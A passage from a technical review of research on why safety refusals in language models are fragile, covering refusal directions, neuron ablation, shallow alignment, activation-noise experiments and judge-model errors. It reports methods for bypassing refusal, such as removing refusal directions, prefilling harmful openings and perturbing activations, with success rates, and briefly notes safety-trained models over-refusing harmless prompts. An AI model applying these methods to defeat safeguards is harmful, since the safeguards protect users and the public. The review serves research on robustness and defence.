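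Unit 42, the company's threat research group, made a stronger claim, that refusal is located in "a thin template layer" that an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable. The data support this for the template but not for the refusal of harmful requests in general, since Liu, Li and Wu themselves conclude that the model still refuses in substance. Their method also selects neurons by their effect on the first token, so it is likely to find the ones that control opening phrases.

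The figure of 50 doesn't carry over to other models either. Disabling 50 neurons reduced the measure by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Other research has found small sets of components that affect more than the format. *Tripwire* (2026) cites a study in which pruning fewer than 0.6% of a layer's neurons broke safety alignment, and *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) claims that one neuron is enough to bypass it. Liu, Li and Wu mention an experiment on Llama 2 in which disabling a single attention head raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64%.

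### Whether a compact mechanism is a fragile one

Many of these studies treat a refusal mechanism made up of only a few directions or neurons as a sign of fragility. That is reasonable if an attacker can remove the whole mechanism. But local robustness depends on how far an activation must move before the model stops refusing, and the number of directions or neurons doesn't determine that distance.

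In the linear example from the previous section, a refusal score of 1 gave a margin of 0.5, or 5% of the activation's length. Raising the constant b by 7 makes the score 8 and the margin 4, or 40% of the activation's length. The decision still depends on the single direction w, but the shortest perturbation that ends the refusal is eight times as long.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a wider margin. Liu, Li and Wu estimate that training raised their refusal measure from about 4 in the base model to about 16. If training had multiplied both w and b by four, the score would have quadrupled but the margin would have stayed the same, because a perturbation would also have four times the effect on the score.

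Spreading refusal over more directions can make it more robust, depending on how the model combines them. Suppose there are k perpendicular directions, each with its own score and a margin of m. If the model refuses only when all the scores are positive, a perturbation of length m along any one direction is enough to prevent refusal, so extra directions only add ways to fail. If one positive score is enough for a refusal, a perturbation must cancel them all, which takes a length of √k · m, or about 2.2m for five directions. The cones have features of both cases, since removing any one of many directions often ended the refusal, but removing several independent ones together ended more refusals.

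A compact representation of refusal can even protect against random noise, because typically only about 1.6% of the noise's length falls along a given direction, as calculated earlier. For a five-dimensional region, the share is √(5/4,096), or about 3.5%, so the noise must still be very large to have much effect, unless it also disrupts refusal in other ways.

The removal tests provide some information about distance. Setting the component along r to zero perturbs an activation by a relative size equal to the absolute cosine between the activation and r. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, so their result bounds the size of a joint perturbation but doesn't give the robust radius of one activation. It also doesn't show whether removing a tenth of the component would have been enough to stop refusal.

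The length of r gives a rough estimate of the margin. If the boundary lies halfway between the average harmful and harmless activations, which the formula doesn't guarantee, a typical harmful activation is about ‖r‖/2 away from it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) divided the length of r by the average activation length at each layer, for three base models that they fine-tuned in different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning and a form of preference optimization both gave a ratio that peaked at around layers 22 to 30 and then fell. When the training examples also included reasoning about whether a request was safe, the ratio rose gradually without a sharp peak. Two models whose refusal directions are computed with the same formula can therefore differ in how far apart their harmful and harmless activations lie.

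Varying the size of the perturbation is a more direct test. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence whose effect lies largely along one direction. Subtracting more of this direction progressively restored compliance. Sensitivity also varies between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions to the models' activations on prompts they normally answered, and refusals rose strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and less in Gemma. This test starts from harmless prompts, so it concerns the distance from compliance to refusal rather than the reverse.

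How compactly a model represents refusal depends partly on its training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked compactness in a small OLMo 2 model to repetitive refusal openings. It used the stable rank of a matrix as its measure, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. When every training refusal starts with the same token, the matrix of target tokens has a stable rank of 1, and with four equally common openings the stable rank is 4. More varied openings tended to spread out the resulting activation changes and made removing a single direction less effective. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) obtained a larger effect by training on longer, more detailed refusals. Removing a direction cut refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in ordinary models, but by at most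 9.1% after this training.

These defences improve resistance to the complete removal of one direction. *INSEP* (2026) points out that earlier defences of this kind protect refusal against the removal of an estimated direction but leave harmful and harmless activations separable. A model could keep refusing after that removal and still stop refusing after a much smaller perturbation in another direction.

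## Why safety training leaves refusal fragile

Safety training lowers a loss computed on the model's responses to training prompts. This loss doesn't measure how the model behaves when its activations are perturbed, so a model can have a low loss even if a small perturbation would stop it from refusing.

### What the training loss measures

Suppose we split a model at some layer. The layers up to that point turn a harmful prompt and the first t − 1 tokens of a refusal into an activation h_t. The remaining layers, written as a function g, turn h_t into probabilities for the next token. The fine-tuning loss given earlier then becomes

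L = −Σ log g(y_t | h_t),

where y_t is the next token of the refusal. (The later layers also use the activations of earlier tokens, which this notation leaves out.) Every h_t in the sum comes from a training prompt followed by part of its training response. A loss that required local robustness would use the worst activation within a radius r:

L_r = Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of [−log g(y_t | h_t + δ)].

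DPO has the same gap, because it also computes its probabilities from undisturbed activations.

A low L doesn't imply a low L_r. In the linear example, suppose the probability of refusal is σ(w·h + b). If w·h + b is 4.6, the probability is 99% and the loss is 0.01, whatever the length of w. But the margin is 2.3 if w has length 2, and only 0.23 if w has length 20.

The gradient of the loss also shrinks once a refusal is probable. For the first token of a refusal, Labunets gives the gradient with respect to the final activation as Wᵀ(p − e), where W is the unembedding matrix, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and e has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. A training step therefore tends to move the activation towards the row of W for a token such as "I". As the probability of "I" approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero, even if the margin is narrow.

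When many refusals start with the same token, these updates have similar directions. In a small OLMo 2 model, Labunets found that the main axis of the resulting activation changes had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Training steps on refusals and on random English words moved activations in opposite ways along the refusal direction. This is moderate evidence that the first tokens of the training refusals help create the refusal direction.

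The lack of a robustness term in the loss doesn't prove that refusal is fragile. Similar prompts produce similar activations, so a large training set constrains the model at many nearby points. Activation plateaus also show that models acquire some robustness that no loss explicitly requires. But the loss doesn't guarantee robustness within any particular radius, so researchers have to measure how far it extends.

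### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. They call this shallow safety alignment. To measure it, they compared aligned models with their base models using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p_aligned(v) log [p_aligned(v) / p_base(v)],

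where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. They took harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions and computed the divergence at each token position, given the instruction and the part of the answer before that position. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

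This pattern alone is not conclusive, because the later tokens of an answer are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, and two models might agree on them even if their training differed a lot. The behavioural tests are more convincing. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models can thus already continue a refusal, and safety training can achieve most of its effect by making them start one.

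Llama-2-7B-Chat normally refused nearly all the harmful instructions. It continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases when its response already began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it began with the first 40.

The probability of a harmful response can depend heavily on its first token. It equals the probability of that token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If these are 0.1% and 90%, the response has a probability of 0.09%. If a perturbation raises the first token's probability to 50%, the response's probability rises to 45%. This holds even if the perturbation stops after the first token, because that token is now part of the text from which the model generates the rest.

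However, the new opening has to lead towards compliance. In the sampling experiments by Howard and colleagues described earlier, most responses were still refusals even at a high temperature, though often worded differently.

Shallow alignment explains why a failure at the first token has such large consequences, but not how easily a perturbation causes that failure. A model with a wide margin at the first token and no protection afterwards would be locally robust at the end of the prompt, but would comply if something forced a different opening.

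### Why training concentrates on early tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example responses don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so the supervised fine-tuning data contains no such cases. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what it would write after one.

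Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e is the one-hot vector for the correct token. If the correct token has probability q, the gradient's length is between 1 − q and √2(1 − q), so a token that the base model already predicts with 99% probability contributes very little to training. Once a refusal has begun, its later words are fairly predictable, so most of the gradient comes from the opening. They prove that under certain assumptions, including near-certain predictions after some position, fine-tuning and DPO leave the later token probabilities close to those of the base model.

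The assumption of near-certainty is too strong for real text. In the paper's own measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5. At that value, the gradient is about half as large as it is for a token with a probability near zero, and there are many more later tokens than early ones. The mechanism probably contributes to shallow alignment, but it doesn't seem strong enough to explain all of it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes another contributing factor, that early tokens affect all later predictions and therefore many terms of the loss.

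How far into a response safety training has an effect also depends on how developers use a given loss. DPO includes harmful answers as rejected responses, so its loss covers their later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that uses a staged curriculum. Standard DPO had some effect at token positions 20 to 100, and the curriculum nearly tripled it, raising the paper's measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models.

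### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues tested whether deeper alignment would help by adding what they call safety recovery examples. Each example contains a harmful prompt x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal r. The loss for these examples is

−log p(r | x, first k tokens of the harmful answer).

They set k to zero half the time and otherwise chose it at random from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, with a weight of 0.2, and on ordinary instructions with a weight of 0.8. The divergence from the base model increased at later positions, and attack success rates fell:

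| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement was largest when the test resembled the training examples.

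Lyu and colleagues found a similar limit when they placed a harmful fragment partway through a refusal instead of at the start. After training in the style of Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued with harmful content in 18.4% to 34.3% of cases, depending on the fragment's length, compared with 3.8% to 20.9% when the fragment came at the start. Training on fragments at random positions lowered the rate for mid-refusal fragments to between 2.7% and 5.9%.

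Each remedy worked best against the kind of disturbance included in its training. But all of these disturbances consist of real tokens, so the tests don't show whether the trained models also tolerate larger perturbations of their activations. Training directly on perturbed activations addresses that case.

### Does safety training change representations?

In the 2025 version of their paper, Gu and colleagues hypothesized more broadly that alignment methods mainly modify output distributions "rather than fundamentally restructuring internal representations". On this view, the harmful behaviour remains in the model, and a perturbation can reactivate it.

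Du and colleagues tested this fairly directly by comparing base and post-trained models. They found that post-training left the location of factual knowledge almost unchanged, and that a direction separating true from false statements worked about equally well in both kinds of model. But the refusal direction of the base Llama-3.1-8B had a very low cosine similarity with that of the instruct model. Removing the instruct model's refusal direction from its activations reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction instead left them at 95%.

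Arditi and colleagues found more continuity between base and chat models. They took refusal directions from four chat models and compared them with activations in the corresponding base models. The cosine similarity was already high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. They concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation. The two results are compatible if harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways inside a base model, and training connects only some of those differences to refusal.

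A model can also still represent content as harmful when it doesn't refuse, as the previous section described for some jailbreaks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of responses. Harmful and harmless content became easier to tell apart from the activations at these tokens as the response grew longer.

The claim by Gu and colleagues is therefore partly right. Safety training leaves much of the model's knowledge in place, including knowledge it could use in a harmful answer, but it changes how the model represents refusal. Neither fact determines the margin, because training could reorganize a representation completely and still leave refused and answered requests close together, or change it only slightly and move them far apart.

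### The gradient asymmetry hypothesis

The 2026 version by Gu and colleagues replaces this explanation with two hypotheses. One, "confidence collapse", is that perturbations make the model's original refusal much less probable. They observed this drop in base and instruct models, but the hypothesis mostly restates the failure, since a model that no longer refuses will usually assign a lower probability to its original refusal.

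The other, more specific hypothesis is "gradient asymmetry". Because safety training strongly suppresses harmful responses, the loss should change more steeply along directions related to harmful compliance than along those related to refusal. A perturbation along one of the steep directions could then end a refusal quickly.

To test this, they computed perturbations from the gradient of the loss on a target sentence, which was either the opening of a harmful answer or a refusal. The table gives the success rates at the most vulnerable layer.

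| Model | Harmful target | Refusal target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 73% | 47% | 26 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74% | 28% | 46 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 64% | 47% | 17 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82% | 49% | 33 points |

The asymmetry is larger in the instruct models, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also exists in the base models, so safety training can't be its only cause. In Llama, the harmful target became more effective after training, which fits the idea of steeper harmful directions. In Qwen, the harmful target's effectiveness hardly changed, and the asymmetry grew because the refusal target became less effective.

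The published formula adds the sign of the gradient to the activation, which to a first approximation increases the loss on the target sentence. If the target is harmful, this should make the harmful sentence less likely. Either the implementation uses the opposite sign, or the perturbation works for a reason the hypothesis doesn't cover.

Gu and colleagues also plotted how the loss on the original response changes along a gradient direction and along a random one. They describe the slope as about three times as steep along the gradient, although the values in the plot, 0.0033 and 0.0014, give a ratio of 2.4. According to the 2025 version, they used 20 prompts and Llama-3.2-3B-Base, which is a base model, so the measurement can't show what safety training does to the loss.

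The comparison in the plot is also the wrong one, because almost any function changes faster along its gradient than along a random direction. In a linear model with about 3,000 dimensions, the function would change roughly 44 times as fast along the sign of its own gradient as along a typical random direction. A ratio of 2.4 is small by that standard, perhaps because the perturbation used the gradient for a different sentence. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to compare harmful and refusal directions in the same model before and after safety training. The table includes this comparison for success rates, but the plot doesn't include it for slopes.

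### Would any ability break?

A simpler explanation for the failures that Gu and colleagues observed is that a large enough perturbation may break any learned behaviour, not just refusal. Their perturbations are as large in norm as the activations themselves. If this explanation is right, perturbations of that size would also break arithmetic or translation.

The argument from the training loss can't rule this out, because it applies to every ability. Pretraining, like safety training, scores predictions only at activations that real text produces. If the lack of a robustness term in the loss were the whole explanation, refusal should be no more fragile than any other ability.

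One reason to doubt the simple version is that the perturbed models often still wrote relevant answers. The judge was told to label a response unsafe only if it was both relevant to the request and harmful, so a successful perturbation left the model able to write such an answer. But a model can write a fluent answer while making many more mistakes in reasoning or recall.

Refusal may also be easy to disrupt because instruct models learn to answer most requests, so a small shift in activations can replace a fluent refusal with an equally fluent answer. A multi-step calculation has no equally natural alternative that is also correct. This difference would make refusal more fragile than arithmetic even if safety training had no special defect. Other learned choices, such as replying in a required language, might be just as fragile.

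*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that the problem extends beyond refusal. Steering Llama-8B-Instruct to reduce over-refusal generally preserved refusals of ordinary harmful requests, but lowered the model's robustness to jailbreaks by 35% to 55%. Steering it to rely more on supplied information similarly worked well under standard conditions but much worse when the data changed. Both experiments used deliberate steering vectors, so the results may not apply to random noise.

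The best way to separate the explanations is to compare refusal with other abilities under the same disturbance. Let F(c) be the refusal rate under a disturbance of relative size c, divided by the undisturbed rate, and let A(c) be the same ratio for accuracy on another task. If F falls while A stays close to 1, refusal is unusually fragile. If both fall together, the disturbance is probably damaging the model in general.

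A fair comparison between refusal and other tasks requires the same layers, tokens, perturbation sizes and method of counting failures. An any-layer rate, which counts a request as broken if the perturbation succeeds at even one layer, isn't comparable with average accuracy across layers. Ideally, the other tasks would include choices between two fluent responses as well as tests of knowledge and reasoning. Some studies of noise and quantization measure both safety and general ability, which makes part of this comparison possible.

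### Training models to reason about safety

Some newer methods train a model to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers. This could make refusal less fragile, because the decision no longer depends on a stock opening phrase and the model has more tokens in which to recover from a disturbance.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its reasoning-based training produces a high KL divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts, and a low one on general prompts. The divergence on safety prompts extends further into the response than Qi and colleagues found. However, a model that has learned to write out a safety assessment will differ from its base model at many positions because it writes different text, so the divergence doesn't show that each position resists a perturbation.

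Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with ordinary fine-tuning, reasoning-based training, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. On a benchmark of direct requests and jailbreaks, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% after reasoning-based training, and 1.2% after ORPO, which had no reasoning in its training data. Reasoning therefore changes the internal mechanism, but training can make models safer without it. These tests used prompts instead of perturbations that suppress refusal.

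The most relevant evidence on activations comes from *Beyond a Single Direction*, which steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B towards compliance. The model complied with 43% of harmful requests when it could write its reasoning as usual and 70% when its reasoning was suppressed. This suggests that reasoning partly restores refusal after a disturbance, but the protection is limited. Gu and colleagues found that random perturbations broke refusals in four distilled reasoning models about as often as in ordinary chat models. These reasoning models had learned to reason in general, though, and reasoning specifically about safety might work better.

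Results for dedicated methods are mixed. *ThinkSafe* (2026) removed the reasoning from the refusals in its training data and found that the effect varied across models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average rate of harmful responses fell slightly without the reasoning, from 29.6% to 27.0%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an explicit assessment and decision before its reply. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the change, so safety still depends heavily on a few tokens. But the training also made the reply more resistant to a wrong decision.

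Training that strengthens refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both were better at refusing harmful goals they had to piece together from separate parts of a text, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other. Similarly, raising the constant b in the linear example widened the margin, but it would also push some harmless requests over the boundary. A larger robust radius is therefore more convincing evidence of better safety training if the model still answers harmless requests.

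## Measuring how easily a disturbed activation undoes refusal

A direct way to test the local robustness of refusal is to disturb a model's activations while it answers harmful requests and count how often it stops refusing. Gu and colleagues did this with 12 open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests. They ran each request once per layer, adding random noise at only that layer. The models have 432 layers in total, so this produced 43,200 responses. A judge model, QwQ-32B, labelled each response as safe or unsafe.

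The noise was as long as the activation itself (a relative size of 1), so the results give little direct information about small perturbations.

### The probe and the success rates

The probe is the negative log-likelihood of the response that a model gives without noise. It is the same sum as the supervised fine-tuning loss given earlier, −Σ log p over the tokens of the response, but the weights stay fixed and the response is the model's own instead of a training example. Gu and colleagues compared its value with and without noise. For example, suppose a refusal has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%. The negative log-likelihood is 1.05. If noise lowers the probability of the first token to 1% and doesn't affect the others, the negative log-likelihood rises to 5.55.

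This probe needs no human labels or examples of harmful answers. Noise raised its value in all four models for which Gu and colleagues plotted it. But the probe measures how far a model departs from its original response, not whether the new response is harmful, so a refusal in different words would also raise the value. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 49 of the 100 requests even without noise. For those requests, an increase means that the model has become less likely to repeat a harmful answer.

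The success rates depend on the judge's labels instead. Let A(i, l) be 1 if the judge labels the response to request i unsafe when the noise is at layer l, and 0 otherwise. With N requests, the success rate at layer l is

S(l) = (1/N) Σ_i A(i, l).

The peak-layer rate is the highest of these values, and the any-layer rate is the share of requests with a success at one layer or more:

peak-layer rate = max_l S(l)

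any-layer rate = (1/N) Σ_i max_l A(i, l)

If noise at layer 5 succeeds on only the first of two requests and noise at layer 20 succeeds on only the second, the any-layer rate is 100% but the peak-layer rate is 50%.

### Results across models

The table shows eight of the 12 models. The last two are reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

| Model | Layers | No noise | Any-layer rate | Peak-layer rate |
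|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 32 | 49% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 18% | 92% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 28 | 26% | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 11% | 80% | 43% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40 | 6% | 52% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 11% | 77% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 42% | 100% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48 | 7% | 93% | 43% |

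The rates with noise can include requests that a model also answers harmfully without noise. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 18 of the 100 requests harmfully without noise, leaving 82. Noise at its most vulnerable layer led to harmful answers to at least 24 of those 82 requests (29%). Counting every layer, noise led to harmful answers to at least 74 (90%).

Both rates select the most successful layers, so neither describes a typical attempt. A rough average can be calculated from a benchmark that Gu and colleagues built from the results for eight of the models. It contains 4,862 cases in which the original response was safe and the response with noise was not. The eight models have 296 layers, so there were 29,600 attempts, about 23,700 of them on requests that the model had handled safely without noise. Noise at an arbitrary layer therefore made a safe response unsafe in about 21% of those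 attempts. That is high for noise that isn't aimed at refusal, but much lower than the any-layer rates.

### Direction

To find out how much the results depend on the particular noise, Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models, using different random seeds (the starting values that determine the random numbers).

| Model | Rate | Seed 42 | Seed 45 | Seed 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | Any-layer | 98% | 98% | 99% |
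| Llama-3.1-8B base | Peak-layer | 66% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Any-layer | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Peak-layer | 42% | 56% | 65% |

Gu and colleagues wrote in the 2025 version that the variation in the peak-layer rate was not substantial, but in the 2026 version they called it notable and took it as evidence of anisotropy, meaning that robustness depends on the direction of the perturbation. The later reading fits the instruct model better. With 100 requests, the difference between two independent rates near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the instruct model's 23-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the base model's 11-point gap could be.

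A seed fixes a whole sequence of random vectors, not a single direction. If every request received a different vector, each rate would average over 100 directions, and the choice of seed should make little difference. The large spread across seeds is easier to explain if many requests at a given layer shared the same vector.

The seeds also affect the comparison between base and instruct models. Gu and colleagues argue that ordinary tests overestimate safety, because the two kinds of model become much more similar under noise. The any-layer rates seem to show this, but they are too close to 100% to leave much room for a difference. At the peak layer, the main results show the gap narrowing under noise from 31 points to 24 for Llama-3.1-8B, but widening from 15 to 20 for Qwen. However, the main results all use seed 42, which gave the instruct Llama its lowest peak-layer rate and the base model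 its highest. Averaged over the three seeds, the two rates are 54% and 60%. The argument is therefore stronger for the Llama pair than the main results suggest, but Qwen has results from only one seed.

The gradient-based perturbations from the previous section are better evidence that direction matters, because they are as long as the random ones. With a harmful target, they raised the peak-layer rate from 41% to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by 29 points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and by 18 points in Qwen's base version. In Llama's base version, the rate fell by 5 points. The increases in the instruct models show that direction matters whether or not the gradient asymmetry hypothesis is correct.

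The increase is smaller than the linear example would predict. In that example, if random noise as long as the activation ended 41% of refusals, the margin would be only about 0.4% of the activation's length, so an equally long perturbation in even roughly the best direction would end every refusal. Some refusals remained, which suggests that the boundary is not flat, or that a single gradient gives a poor direction for some requests.

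### Layers and requests

The success rate varied considerably between layers, often with several peaks. The highest was at layer 24 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 19 in the instruct version. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was at layer 25 in the base version and layer 17 in the instruct version. The 2025 version of the paper emphasized that successes concentrate around "fragile layers". By 2026, Gu and colleagues had concluded that robustness is distributed across the network and that looking for a single weak layer is a mistake.

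The data support the later conclusion, partly because they aren't precise enough to locate the weakest layer. A rate near 50% at one layer has a standard error of 5 points, so two layers with similar true rates can easily swap ranks. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, the peak was at layer 14 instead of 19 for the same Qwen instruct model, and at layer 23 instead of 25 for the base Llama. Neither model had been trained further between the tests, so when a study reports that training moved the weakest layer, the training may not be the cause.

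Gu and colleagues also plotted the outcome for every combination of request and layer. Successful disturbances formed vertical stripes, which means that if disturbing one layer undid the refusal of a request, disturbing many other layers usually did too. They concluded that vulnerability depends more on the request and its path through the network than on the particular layer.

This is plausible, because an activation close to the boundary at one layer is likely to be close at the next. But part of the pattern would appear even if requests didn't differ in this way. Noise persists in the residual stream, so runs with noise at neighbouring layers disturb many of the same computations. A request that a model answers harmfully without noise can also produce a stripe along the whole column, and for the base Llama this could apply to 49 of the 100 requests. A plot limited to requests that the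 model refuses without noise would be more informative.

### Accumulation over tokens

Gu and colleagues added noise before every generated token. Both the any-layer and the peak-layer rate generally rose as they increased the response length from 20 to 100 tokens, though the rates fluctuated more in the base models. The KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without noise also increased steadily over the first 20 tokens, whether they added the noise at layer 5, 15 or 27. They call this a snowball effect.

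A small risk at each token can add up. If every token had an independent 1% chance of turning a refusal into compliance, 18% of refusals would fail within 20 tokens and 63% within 100. Real tokens aren't independent, so these figures are only an illustration.

However, neither measurement isolates the accumulation of noise. Once the disturbed model picks a different token, the two runs continue from different texts, and their probabilities would diverge even if the noise stopped. A longer response also gives the judge more to assess. If a model begins with general remarks and becomes specific after 60 tokens, the judge may rate its response safe at 20 tokens but unsafe at 100. A cleaner experiment would keep the response at 100 tokens and vary only how many of them receive noise.

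### The judge's errors

To choose a judge, Gu and colleagues had people label 100 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. QwQ-32B agreed with the human labels in 79% of cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 69% and GPT-4 in 62%. Even 79% is not high for this task. The responses were probably generated without noise, since the description of the test doesn't mention any, and QwQ-32B labelled only 11% of this model's responses without noise as harmful. If the human labellers found a similar share, a judge that called every response safe would have agreed with them in about 89% of cases.

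Overall agreement doesn't determine whether a success rate is too high or too low. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected value of a measured rate as

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels harmful. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems.

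If the judge has the same error rates with and without noise, the measured difference in compliance rates is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference, so the judge's errors make the effect of noise at any layer look smaller than it is. A misleading increase can arise only if noise changes the error rates, for instance by producing odd text that the judge mistakes for compliance.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses may not carry over to unusual ones. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a response could raise the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses to jailbreak attempts and direct requests, all of which one judge had flagged as harmful. The human labellers rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges performed close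 to chance on a balanced selection, and their accuracy depended on both the attack and the model. Responses that a judge has already flagged are unusually difficult cases, so these figures don't give an error rate for QwQ-32B. Gu and colleagues tested their judge on only one model and applied it to 12.

The rates without noise are also uncertain. QwQ-32B labelled 18% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmful, but Du and colleagues, in the test described earlier, found that the same model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests. The 2025 version also gives a rate of 45% for this model on the other 420 AdvBench requests, before any additional training, but doesn't state clearly whether that test included noise. If it didn't, the rate was two and a half times the 18% on the first 100 requests, which would be a surprisingly large difference within one collection.

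The benchmark's successes are also hard to interpret because the responses were only 50 tokens long, or roughly 200 characters of English. As an example of success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gu and colleagues show a single sentence that announces a guide to the requested topic but contains no instructions. A judge can reasonably label this unsafe, since the model has stopped refusing, but the sentence doesn't show that the model would go on to give a usable answer or that it wouldn't return to refusing a few sentences later. Success rates rise up to 100 tokens, which suggests that models don't usually return to refusing that quickly while the noise continues.

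### Many attempts for each request

The any-layer rate gives the noise one chance per layer, from 28 chances in the smallest models to 80 in the largest. The rate without noise comes from a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such figures measure different things, much like survival rates over different numbers of years. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

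1 − (1 − p)^K.

If noise never ended a refusal, but the judge wrongly labeled 5% of refusals harmful, independently at each layer, a model with 28 layers would still have an any-layer rate of 1 − 0.95^28, or 76%. With 80 layers, the rate would be 98%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, had a measured rate of 80%.

But the judge's errors can't be both that frequent and independent in every model. The same calculation predicts a rate of 87% for Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 40 layers, though the measured rate was 52%. It predicts 98% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the measured rate was again well below that. Either the judge wrongly flags fewer than 5% of these models' refusals, or its errors fall repeatedly on the same requests.

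A judge that misreads one response to a request will probably misread others, because responses to the same request share a topic and often much of their wording. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' accuracy varied widely between requests. The judges also tended to fail on the same responses. One judge was 54% accurate overall but only 17% accurate on responses that all the other judges had labelled wrongly.

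The size of this effect depends on how concentrated the judge's errors are across requests. If the judge has a 50% error rate on a tenth of the requests and makes no errors on the rest, its average error rate is still 5%, but the false any-layer rate is only about 10%, because the other requests never produce a false success. For a 28-layer model that always refuses, an average false-positive rate of 5% can therefore add between 5 and 76 percentage points to the any-layer rate.

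The same applies to real successes. Extra attempts barely raise the any-layer rate if a few requests are close to the boundary and fail at most layers, but they push it towards 100% if every request has a small chance of failing at each layer. The results suggest a mixture of the two. Many requests failed repeatedly, which appears as stripes in the plot, but the any-layer rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still more than twice its peak-layer rate.

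Repeated attempts can produce high success rates even without access to activations. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat to each of 160 unmodified requests, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success, although they note that some of the requests weren't clearly harmful. An earlier study reported a 31% success rate for single responses to the same requests. A fair baseline for the any-layer rate would therefore sample as many responses from the undisturbed model as it has layers.

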